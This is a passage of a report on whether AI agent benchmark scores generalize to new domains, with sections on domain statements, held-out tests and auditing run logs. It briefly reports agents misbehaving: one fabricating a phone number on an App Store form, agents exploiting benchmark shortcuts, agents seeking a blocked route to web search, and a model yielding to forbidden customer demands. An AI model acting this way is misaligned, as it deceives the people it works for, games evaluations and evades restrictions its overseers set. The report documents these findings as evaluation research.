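| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 60.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 69.4 | 86.9 |

The agent did useful work in all three environments, and the same configuration was best in all three. But nobody could have predicted from the agent's 79.4 on Terminal-Bench that it would score 27.6 on the games. These scores are not on the same scale, since the games and mazes reward an agent for using few actions. The ranking of configurations was also not fully consistent. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 20 points on the games but trailed it by 3 in the mazes.

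Rodionov also tested whether an improvement found in one environment would help in the others. While working on the games, he replaced the instruction to continue until the task was complete with one to stop and report any difficulty. A script then told the agent to carry on, without advice. This raised the average score on the games by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and setting. It also raised the score in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, which he had not used to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the changes were small, and some scores rose while others fell.

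A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 still outscored the general agent with the new instruction on that benchmark, by 18 points with GPT-5.5 on high and by 7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol on maximum. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because both scores were approaching 100. Stronger models may also be increasingly able to devise the procedures that developers used to write for them, which would narrow the gap too.

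### A benchmark with 354 domains

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniaBench*, tested models across far more domains. They listed 354 domains using app stores, product documents and job descriptions, then built simulated environments with tools and records for the agents to use. The main results cover a difficult set of 644 tasks. For most of these tasks, an agent passes only if it meets every requirement on a list. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 58.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 57.1%.

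The benchmark sorts its domains into business, consumer and employee tasks. Across the 22 models, the published scores on business and consumer tasks correlate at about 0.95, and a model's two scores differ by about 4 points on average. A model's score on one type of task therefore predicted both its rank and its approximate score on the other.

However, the two areas had a lot in common, because the same team generated the tasks in the same ways, with similar tools and simulated users. The type of task made a bigger difference than the area. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.2 had almost the same overall score, but on 60 tasks that mainly involved choosing, scheduling or allocating, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 65% and GLM-5.2 passed 27%. On 200 tasks where the agent received the whole request at the start, GLM-5.2 led by 69% to 59%. A company that wants an agent for hospital rosters might therefore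 learn more from an airline scheduling test than from a test about other hospital work.

Most of the 354 domains have very few tasks, so the results can't show how well an agent does in any one domain. Success was also hard to repeat. Shen and colleagues ran two of the weaker models up to eight times on each task, and the share of tasks a model passed every time fell quickly as the number of runs grew.

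### Tests that hide what an agent can do

Restrictions can also lower a score. To find the hardest valid tasks in their collection, Shi and colleagues had people review the candidates, and the reviewers rejected roughly a third as broken. Four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark required the agent to respond to simulated events that the software never triggered, so every agent ran out of time. On one programming task, the grader required exact labels and log messages that the instructions had not mentioned, so it failed correct solutions.

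The researchers kept 82 tasks. The best score was 28.0%, by GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The same model scored 19.5% with Terminus-2, a plainer scaffold without built-in image and web tools. Both scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately started with tasks that leading models had mostly failed, so neither should be taken as these agents' success rate on agent work in general.

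*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways that benchmarks underestimate agents. An agent that is able to do a task may still fail because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on how many requests a service accepts, or a badly made button. A person could clear such an obstacle in seconds, but nobody can do so by hand across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

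Small budgets have a similar effect. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler. Benchmark designers can't spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks, so they choose shorter tasks or stop the agents early. The scores are therefore little evidence of what the agents could do with more time and money.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding what they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test, and study the record of what it did.

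### An iPhone app with one avoidable intervention

In their first test of this kind, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing requirements than the programming. These included security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own Mac environment and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

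The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent changed how it did these checks without being prompted, cutting its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

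People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had forgotten where to find login details it had already received. A test that allowed no help would have recorded a failure, even though the agent did almost all the work.

Counting only the avoidable intervention is reasonable for a study of what the model can do, but a customer would also have to deal with the crash. The researchers acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgment call. They had also spent about eight hours on preparation and fixed problems in two practice runs.

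The record showed other faults that the published app did not reveal. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store picture has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the test does not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

### Feasibility and reliability

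The app experiment shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's process under favorable conditions, but not how often it would. A single success could come from an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time. If ten teams each try something with a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one will have a success to publish.

Twenty successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 86%. Twenty runs would cost $20,000 at $1,000 each, although Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the cost by a factor of ten. The runs would also have to be similar to the customer's own projects, because building twenty breathing apps would be weak evidence that an agent could build a banking app.

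For some decisions, feasibility is all that matters. A spammer whose agent gets only 10% of its apps approved could still get 100 poor apps into the App Store by submitting 1,000. Apple would need to prepare long before agents became reliable, so Kapoor and colleagues told the company about their result four weeks before publishing it. But a 10% success rate is useless to a business that wants to launch one important app.

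A failure is also weak evidence about later agents. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months. A company that found agents too unreliable for a job in 2025 should test current ones before ruling them out.

### When a narrow result deserves broad weight

Claims that one agent is better than another need the least evidence. If an agent clearly outperforms others on several unrelated benchmarks, it will probably outperform them in a new domain. This is less certain if their scores are close or the new domain is highly specialized.

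To predict how often an agent will succeed, a buyer also needs to know how other agents have done in the new domain. Suppose earlier agents with coding scores of 70% to 80% settled 50% to 60% of an insurer's claims correctly. A new agent that scores 82% on coding will probably settle around 60% correctly. If no agent has handled the insurer's claims before, the buyer can't estimate that rate from the coding score alone.

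The agent must also be the same in both domains. A result deserves more weight if the builders used a general scaffold, did not train the model specifically for the test, and can supply the same tools elsewhere. Success is also more likely to carry over between similar tasks, and similarity in how the agent has to work may matter more than similarity in subject, as the scheduling problems in *OmniaBench* suggest.

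A narrow test result can underestimate an agent's wider performance if the test was harder than the job. An agent that handles vague requests, cluttered files and failing websites on its own will probably do at least as well for a company that gives it clear instructions, tidy records and a colleague to ask. In the inflation formula, R is then higher than T, so a buyer who lowered the score to correct for inflation would make the estimate less accurate.

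## How to state the domain of a claim

A buyer can't judge whether a test was easier or harder than the intended job unless the seller describes the test. Researchers and regulators in several fields have worked out what such a description should contain.

### Operational design domains for software

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI in general. She argued that a model without a stated domain has too many uses, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to assess. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys one general model in several fields should assess the risks of each intended use separately.

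Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five headings:

- the application, such as law or human health
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the system handles
- the parts of the system through which harm could come, such as its training data or interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as data and money

The heading on people is especially useful for claims about ability because it distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting an agent's mistakes and being accountable for them. A seller who says only that a human is in the loop doesn't tell the buyer which kind of help the agent had.

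Khlaaf designed the headings to uncover hazards, so they don't cover the success rate or the rule that decides success. A seller could fill in all five without telling the buyer how often the agent works.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, formally define the operational design domain (ODD) for agents built on language models. Of all the world states the agent could reach during deployment, the ODD is the subset in which it is certified to act. Five things define this subset: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), who has authorized what, and social rules such as privacy. The first three come from existing work on ODDs. Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because language-model agents work inside institutions.

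A second set of limits, (L, Π, H), determines how freely the agent may act inside the permitted subset. L is the level of autonomy, Π the permitted actions and tools, and H the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim, so the robot may use it only below a certain speed.

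A refund agent could have similar limits. The software might let it act only if the customer has logged in and the order is in the database. It could issue refunds under $50 on its own, ask a clerk about larger ones, and stop for a check after 20 steps. Unlike a written description, software can test these conditions before every action. But it tests them against its own estimate of the situation, so every condition appears to hold if a thief has logged in with a stolen password.

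Bensalem and colleagues have only sketched this design. They list several unsolved problems, including how to keep its guarantees valid when conditions drift from those in which the agent was certified.

### Five degrees of generality

The generality scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reduces the description to a single number. Zero means no ability at all, and the five degrees above it are:

| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
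|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo, which plays only Go |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo car |
| 3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The scale helps check headlines. A company that calls its meeting scheduler an "AI office worker" is claiming at least level 3 but has evidence only for level 1 or 2.

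Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is too coarse to replace a description of the test. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, gets the same score of 3 as a model that could operate a computer. The definitions refer to operating "successfully" without setting a pass rate, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that consistent measurement needs more work. They also see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, because an agent's level can change with its tools and setting.

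### Precedents in medicine, psychology and benchmarking

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long reviewed many medical devices for a stated intended use, and a major change to that use requires a new review. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorization covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specified one camera model. It did not allow the maker to advertise the software for children, however accurate the software was in adults.

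An intended-use statement limits what the manufacturer may claim more than how customers use the device, since doctors can often use it in other ways on their own judgment. Buyers of software agents will likewise try them on jobs the seller never tested, but they can at least see from a similar statement when they are doing so.

Psychologists, like agent testers, test a small sample and want to draw conclusions about a much larger group. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, complained that few papers identify the larger group and that even fewer justify generalizing to it. They proposed that every empirical paper include a statement naming the people, materials and procedures to which its results should apply, with reasons based on evidence or theory. The statement would also mention anything about the time or culture that might matter.

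One of their examples concerns bridge players, who overestimated how well they would do in each session. In the sample statement, they predict the same overconfidence in other games where people regularly face the same opponents, but warn that the full pattern might hold only in games that, like bridge, combine skill and luck. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* uses the term "known unknowns" for such factors, which might change the result but which the researchers did not vary.

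Simons and colleagues explain that researchers who name all adults as their target population accept a repeat of the study with any sample of adults as a direct test of their finding. Similarly, a company that claims its agent handles "customer service" should accept a test on any customer-service requests, including billing disputes, even if it never tried the agent on them.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks includes 13 reporting items. Some concern openness, such as publishing the tasks and the grading software. Others involve stating which capability the developers mean to measure, estimating the effect of flaws they could not fix, and reporting statistical uncertainty. The last two are comparisons with a non-AI baseline, usually people, and with a trivial agent.

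None of the ten benchmarks assessed met every reporting item, and the reports on eight omitted weaknesses in their design or implementation. Tau-bench's report did not include a comparison with people or with a trivial agent. Testing a trivial agent would have revealed the airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The reporting items cover only the benchmarks, not the claims that companies base on them.

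### A one-page domain statement

Each of these proposals leaves out something that a buyer of an agent needs, but their parts can be combined on one page. Suppose a vendor advertises Tern, an invented customer-service agent, with the headline "Tern resolves 92% of customer service requests". The vendor tested it on 600 requests to an online furniture shop, and 552 ended correctly. The table gives a domain statement for that test. The middle column gives each item's source, and "new" marks items that are in none of the proposals.

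| Item | Origin | Entry for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included and excluded | Medical devices and ODDs; share of the work is new | Order tracking, returns and address changes, which are 55% of the shop's requests. Excludes damaged goods, warranty disputes, complaints and phone calls |
| Environment and who prepared it | ODDs; Hua and Lian | Copy of the shop's order system, with a language model playing the customer. The vendor prepared it and removed duplicate customer accounts |
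| Tools and scaffold | ODDs for agents; benchmark checklist | Order lookup, return labels, address changes and refunds up to $200, in the standard product with the shop's return rules added |
| Human interventions per run | ODDs for the human's role; the count is new | 0.1. A clerk corrected Tern once in each of 60 runs, and 48 of those runs ended correctly |
| Success rule | Benchmark checklist | One attempt. The order database must be right, and a reviewer must find no error in the reply |
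| Comparison group | Benchmark checklist | Shop staff, 94% on the same requests. An agent that does nothing, 0% |
| How tasks were chosen | Psychology | The shop drew 600 at random from a month of requests of the three kinds, after the vendor had stopped changing Tern |
| Conditions known to cause failure | Psychology | Orders split into several parcels: 21 of 50 correct without help. Untested: customers with two accounts |
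| Date and version | Psychology for the date; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for the version; the expiry rule is new | September 2026, Tern 4.1. Lapses if the model, tools or return rules change |

The environment entry includes how the agent's files were chosen, as recommended by Hua and Lian, who built the PharmaCo test. Here the entry shows that the vendor removed duplicate accounts, which Tern would encounter in the live system.

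The statement also shows that the 92% includes 48 requests that succeeded only because a clerk stepped in. Tern handled the other 504 correctly by itself, which is 84% of those tested, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Nobody tested Tern on the remaining 45% of the shop's requests. If it failed at all of them, it would handle 0.55 × 84% = 46% of the shop's requests unaided, and if it succeeded at all of them, it would handle 91%. If readers take the original 92% to mean that Tern works alone, the figure is slightly above even the best case.

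The vendor could instead write:

> Tern correctly handled 84% of order-tracking, return and address-change requests without human help, in a test with simulated customers at one online shop. The shop's staff correctly handled 94%.

This claim is as strong as the evidence allows. "Tern can help with some customer requests" would also be true, but it would hide a good result from buyers who need exactly these three jobs done. The evidence doesn't support adding that Tern can take over at least 46% of the shop's requests, because that assumes Tern would do as well with real customers as with simulated ones. On tau-bench, one agent's success rate was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people.

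### An open-ended agent has no complete list of conditions

A furniture shop's order system has a limited number of functions, but a general assistant with a web browser and a command line can attempt almost anything. Bensalem and colleagues write that the possible failures of such agents "cannot be enumerated at design time". The comparison with cars is also imperfect. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that calls for standardized documents on agents' capabilities and intended uses, concedes that cars operate in a "somewhat bounded domain".

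A domain statement has to describe where the evidence came from, which is feasible because any test has a finite number of tasks, tools and users. It doesn't have to list every way an agent could fail, and whatever it leaves out counts as untested. Simons and colleagues treat unknown conditions in much the same way, asking authors to list the limits they know or have reason to suspect, then add a standard sentence saying they have no reason to expect others. Any further limits that later studies find add to what the field knows.

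When mistakes would be serious, the seller can also make the agent's real domain finite by restricting what it is allowed to do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding AI components with simpler systems that check their behavior, because testing alone cannot provide very high confidence. If Tern's refund tool rejects anything above $200, the seller doesn't have to predict every reason Tern might try to refund $5,000.

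This reply works well for Tern but less well for a general assistant. People buy a general assistant largely for jobs that nobody listed, and a domain statement gives no success rate for those. Even a listed task can include unexpected cases. "Returns" includes a widow returning a chair from her late husband's account, just as "freeways" in Waymo's approved domain included lanes closed for construction.

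### Companies can draw the domain around their successes

Suppose a vendor tests an agent on ten kinds of request, 60 of each, and the agent's true success rate is 80% on all of them. If the vendor then picks the three best-scoring kinds and calls them the domain, luck alone will raise the average score to about 85%, even if every line of the domain statement is accurate.

A vendor can prevent disputes over what an agent's domain was by fixing it before the test. *Constraints on Generality* proposed its statements partly to support repeat studies, and a follow-up, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), explains why the timing matters. After a repeat study, people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly, so they may be unable to settle whether the repeat was fair. Stating the constraints in the original paper removes that ambiguity. Without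 a domain stated in advance, the same kind of dispute can arise when an agent fails at a customer's site and the vendor responds that the customer's requests were never in its domain.

A vendor can legitimately choose a domain after seeing results if it then tests the agent again on new requests. Companies should find out what their agents do well and sell them for that. In the example, a second test on the three chosen kinds of request would be expected to give 80%, and the vendor could honestly advertise that figure. The share-of-work entry also makes narrowing visible, because a vendor that drops seven of ten equally common kinds of request has to lower its reported coverage from 100% to 30%.

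A buyer still can't see the tests that a vendor ran privately and never mentioned. A vendor could write ten statements in advance and publish only the one its tests supported. Waymo and the maker of IDx-DR had less freedom to do this, since a regulator approved the stated domain before the product went into general use. Agent vendors can't fully solve this problem themselves, but an outside body could help by recording each statement before testing begins.

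### Readers ignore fine print

Scientists have included limitations in their papers for decades, but this hasn't done much to restrain their conclusions. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a survey of 300 biomedical papers, found that 219 (73%) acknowledged at least one limitation. Only 5% did so in the abstract, the part most people read. Of the 219, 183 did not temper their conclusions because of the limitations.

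*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reviewed medical papers for claims that went beyond the people studied. About 63% of the papers mentioned limits on how far their results applied, and 52% of those made such claims anyway. Among papers that mentioned no such limits, the share was about 56%, calculated from the review's totals. The gap is too small to show that mentioning limits had any effect.

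Both studies show that a separate section on limits can appear alongside a conclusion that doesn't reflect those limits. Similarly, a product page could easily state the domain at the bottom and still make broader claims above it. Both studies examined what authors wrote, so they don't show directly that readers skip the limitations.

The best reply is to put the most important limits in the claim itself, as in the rewritten headline for Tern, which names the three kinds of request and the simulated customers. The full page is then for the few people who will use it, such as a purchasing department, a journalist checking the figure or a researcher repeating the test. Even one careful reader can help others by pointing out that a claim is broader than its evidence.

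A vendor can't control how others repeat the claim, though, and a headline may drop the conditions, as one did with the bracket sorting at Mercedes-Benz. "Tern handled 84% of requests" is shorter than the accurate version and will probably be repeated more often. This is the only one of the three objections that remains unanswered. Someone could test it by showing some buyers the headline alone and others the headline with the domain statement, then asking both groups which jobs they would give the agent.

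## How to test whether a claim holds outside its domain

However well Tern's vendor describes its furniture-shop test, it needs other, well-chosen tests to find out how Tern would do at a bank. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out test should differ from what its builders worked with. They distinguished four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them.

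| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Example | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | School maths problems | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Booking flights, even after a website redesign | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
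| Tasks in many domains | Web browsing and robotics | New domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose designers had only said they would add one. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level of generality the designers intended, so a few benchmarks may be misclassified.

Some later benchmarks, such as *ARC-AGI-3*, hold out more. Its private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The check for whether two games differed was to try to write one program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If that was possible, the games were probably too alike. The benchmark is a demanding test of new tasks, but it doesn't hold out a domain, because every private game is still a grid game.

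*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generates fresh engineering problems from a private seed. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.973 on the public problems and 0.995 on the fresh ones, so there was no sign that it had memorized answers. However, the fresh problems came from the same 41 families, so they don't test whether an agent can handle new kinds of problems. Even *OmniaBench*, which covers 354 domains, tests whether an agent's ability extends to new domains only where its builders could not prepare for them.

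### Eight checks

To generalize from a test, one has to assume that the success rate is right, the tasks are representative, the environment is similar, and the agent will have the same tools and human help. Each check in this section tests at least one of these assumptions.

| Check | Premise it tests | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one condition at a time | Whichever one the change affects | A new set of runs per change | Changes that do harm only together |
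| Have a second person build the environment | Similar environment | Nearly double the building work | Assumptions both builders share |
| Remove the tailored scaffold | Same tools | A new set of runs | Tailoring in the model's training |
| Leave out a whole domain during development | Representative tasks | Giving up useful training material | Domains unlike any the testers collected |
| Report the worst domain beside the average | Representative tasks | Enough tasks in every domain | Weak spots within a domain |
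| Reweight results to the user's mix of tasks | Representative tasks | Records of the user's work | Kinds of task nobody tested |
| Read the run logs | Correct success rate, same human help | Many hours of human or model reading | Help or training that left no trace |
| Count departures from the stated domain in use | All four, after the sale | Continuous monitoring | Departures the software doesn't recognize |

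### Changing one condition at a time

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that can vary: the user's instructions, the task, the environment and the domain. Suppose an agent books flights on one airline's website 90% of the time. A tester could reword the requests, then go back to the original wording and ask for seat changes, then try ordinary bookings on a second airline's site, and finally move to another domain such as online banking. If success drops to 60% only on the second airline's site, the tester can look for the cause in the change of environment.

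Small drops in performance are hard to detect. If each condition has its own set of 100 tasks and the agent passes about 80% of them, a gap of less than about 11 points could be chance. Using the same tasks in both conditions makes smaller gaps easier to detect. Testing one change at a time can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. An agent might handle vague requests and cluttered files separately but fail when it gets both, because it can't determine what to search for.

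Some developers already run tests like this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports changing only the scaffold, with the same model, settings and tasks, and finds that the model's abilities carried over well, though this is the developer's assessment of its own model. Such tests can also show that abilities do not carry over. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate runs from one scaffold and then tested it in another, where only 17.7% of its submissions were valid. A version of the same model trained by trial and error on synthetic tasks reached 83.9% in the same unfamiliar scaffold.

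A second person building the environment should work from a description of the job, without looking at the first version. In the drug-company test, changing only which expert picked the files changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Two builders from the same company may still leave out the same things, such as rude customers.

Removing a tailored scaffold shows how much an agent's score depends on it, but the agent may use different amounts of computation with and without the scaffold. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the tailored scaffold beat Rodionov's general agent by 18 points but cost about 4.5 times as much to run by his token-based measure, so some of its lead may have come from extra reasoning.

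He then added back only the script that restarted the game whenever the agent lost. The agent already had instructions on when to restart, yet the script recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap, depending on the model and setting. With the strongest configuration, it recovered about a third of the gap and raised the cost by 5%. This matters to a buyer moving the agent to new work, because a restart script is much easier to rebuild than an entire scaffold.

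### Agents tuned in one domain and tested in others

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) describes the strictest way to leave out a domain, which is to train on all the others, test on the one left out, and repeat until each domain has been left out once. The builders must also leave the agent unchanged between training and testing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a design which works in every domain after being retrained there is different from a single agent that works in domains it never trained on.

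Researchers often do the reverse, training in one domain and testing in the rest, because it is simpler. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, in points.

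| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

On average, training added 41.5 points in the environment where the agent trained and 3.4 points in the others. But the copy trained in the grid world became much worse at shopping, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

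When Xi and colleagues trained the model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Anyone who had relied on this weaker test, holding out only the harder shopping tasks, would have greatly overestimated how well the training generalized.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found similar damage in Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. Training in WebShop raised its success rate there by 23.6 points but cut its success rate at household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the training environment, which the agent had to learn to ignore, its success rate at chores fell only to 17.8%.

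The results also suggest that testers can't judge how far apart two domains are by how they look. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's chores. A model that started at 18.0% in SciWorld scored 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, but 13.0% after training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle. Three points is a small difference, but training on Sokoban also hurt performance less overall than training on ALFWorld.

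These were small, old models trained in one environment at a time, whereas the leading companies train on many. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports better transfer from training on a range of generated environments. Average scores rose by 0.63 in unfamiliar environments of a similar kind, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 in two more distant groups, which changed the structure of the decisions or limited the agent's chances to experiment. The trained model also improved on outside benchmarks, including one on travel planning, where plan quality rose from 0.700 to 0.794. Transfer is therefore possible, but a test in a neighboring domain can overstate how much to expect in more distant ones.

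A low score in a new domain may only mean that the domain is hard, so it helps to compare it with the score of a system tuned for that domain. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tuned each team of cooperating agents for one of six domains, adjusting the agents' roles and which agents exchanged messages. With one tuning method, the team tuned on legal questions scored 63.5% on law and 55.8% on average in the other five domains. The five teams tuned for those domains averaged 56.3% on their own subjects, only half a point more than the legal team, so most of the legal team's drop of almost 8 points reflected the difficulty of the other domains.

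The team tuned on yes-or-no questions failed to transfer to other domains. It scored 72.5% on its own questions and 11.7% elsewhere, where teams tuned for those domains averaged 54.5%. It often could not answer in any format other than yes or no. To find out whether an ability transferred, testers therefore need to compare the agent with one prepared for the new domain. A buyer who only wants to know how often the agent will succeed can use the raw score.

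So and colleagues also tuned a team on a mix of all six domains, using the same total number of examples. It averaged 56.8%, close to the home teams' 57.5%. Mixing domains may be a good way to build a broader agent, but it left no unseen domain to test the team on.

### One buyer's mix of tasks

Suppose a vendor advertises that its agent "completes 87% of office tasks" after testing it on 400 tasks in four domains. The agent's builders had never worked on supplier disputes before the test. The last column shows how one buyer's work divides among the four domains.

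| Domain | Passed | Success rate | Buyer's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 152 of 160 | 95% | 10% |
| Expenses | 108 of 120 | 90% | 20% |
| Reports | 68 of 80 | 85% | 30% |
| Supplier disputes | 20 of 40 | 50% | 40% |

The vendor's arithmetic is correct, since the agent passed 348 of 400 tasks. But scheduling makes up 40% of the test and only 10% of this buyer's work. With the buyer's mix, the expected success rate is

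0.1 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 73%.

The margin of error is about 7 points, and nearly all of it comes from the disputes. With only 40 dispute tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 35% to 65%. Adding 160 more dispute tasks would narrow the interval to roughly 7 points either way.

The success rate in the worst domain is useful to buyers who don't know their own mix of work. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest part, so if these four rates are right, the agent's overall rate on any mix of the four kinds of work would be at least 50%. Other kinds of work could still bring it below that. If the four domains cover 80% of what this buyer's staff do, the agent's success rate across all their work could be anywhere from 58% to 78%, depending on how it does on the other 20%.

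The claim about office tasks in general doesn't survive, but the vendor could truthfully write:

In tests on office work, the agent completed 95% of scheduling tasks, 90% of expense tasks and 85% of reports, but only 50% of supplier disputes, a kind of task it had not been prepared for.

The buyer can add that it expects about 73% on its own mix of the four, provided its tasks are about as hard as the vendor's. It might also decide to use the agent only for scheduling and expenses.

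### Reading the logs

A log records what the agent saw, did and submitted, so it can reveal a pass the agent didn't earn. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked each log to see whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the shortcut earned credit. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score.

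In one case, the agent had to discover an efficient way to sort numbers. It submitted a published solution and received full marks, although its log contained no search. The agent may not have broken any rules, but the task no longer tested whether it could discover a solution itself.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the logs from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut had raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00. Those comparisons come from cases where a shortcut was known to matter, so they don't show how inflated a typical benchmark score is.

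Logs can also show that a test was unfair to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, including contradictory rules, ambiguous instructions and database errors. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

In the same logs, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for something the rules forbade, even though the two models scored about the same. An airline whose real customers push harder than the simulated ones would have reason to prefer Gemini.

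Reading millions of words of logs by hand is impractical, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend that a language model search them for a precisely defined behavior and that people check a sample of its classifications. The model will make some mistakes, but this method is cheaper than running many more tests, and searching logs can reveal unexpected behavior. Rodionov thought he had cut off his agents' access to web search, but he found in his logs that they had tried another route to it in 15 of 8,424 runs. He discarded all five blocks of results that contained those runs, whether or not the searches had worked.

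### Counting departures in deployment

After a sale, the vendor or buyer can use software to record whether each request falls within the domain statement. If 120 of Tern's first 1,000 requests at a new shop are about damaged goods or warranties, 12% of its work there is outside the domain its vendor tested. Staff could then check how Tern handled a random sample of those requests. If the share doubled after the shop began selling electric lamps, the vendor would know to run a new test before complaints arrived.

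Counting the cases that fall outside a claim's domain is easier than judging the results in those cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that practitioners often have no correct answers to compare outputs with, or get them late and at high cost. Workshop participants also warned that automatic requests for feedback mostly get answers from unhappy users.

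Privacy is another obstacle, since the most informative logs contain customers' messages. Some use never reaches the logs because employees turn to AI tools on their personal accounts. Rao and colleagues also found no trusted common standards for monitoring, so two vendors who both report "5% out of domain" may have counted different things. And the software that sorts requests can fail to recognize one that is out of domain, just as a self-driving car can fail to recognize a closed lane. If a warranty dispute is misclassified as an ordinary return, the count will be too low.

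### Held-out domains wear out

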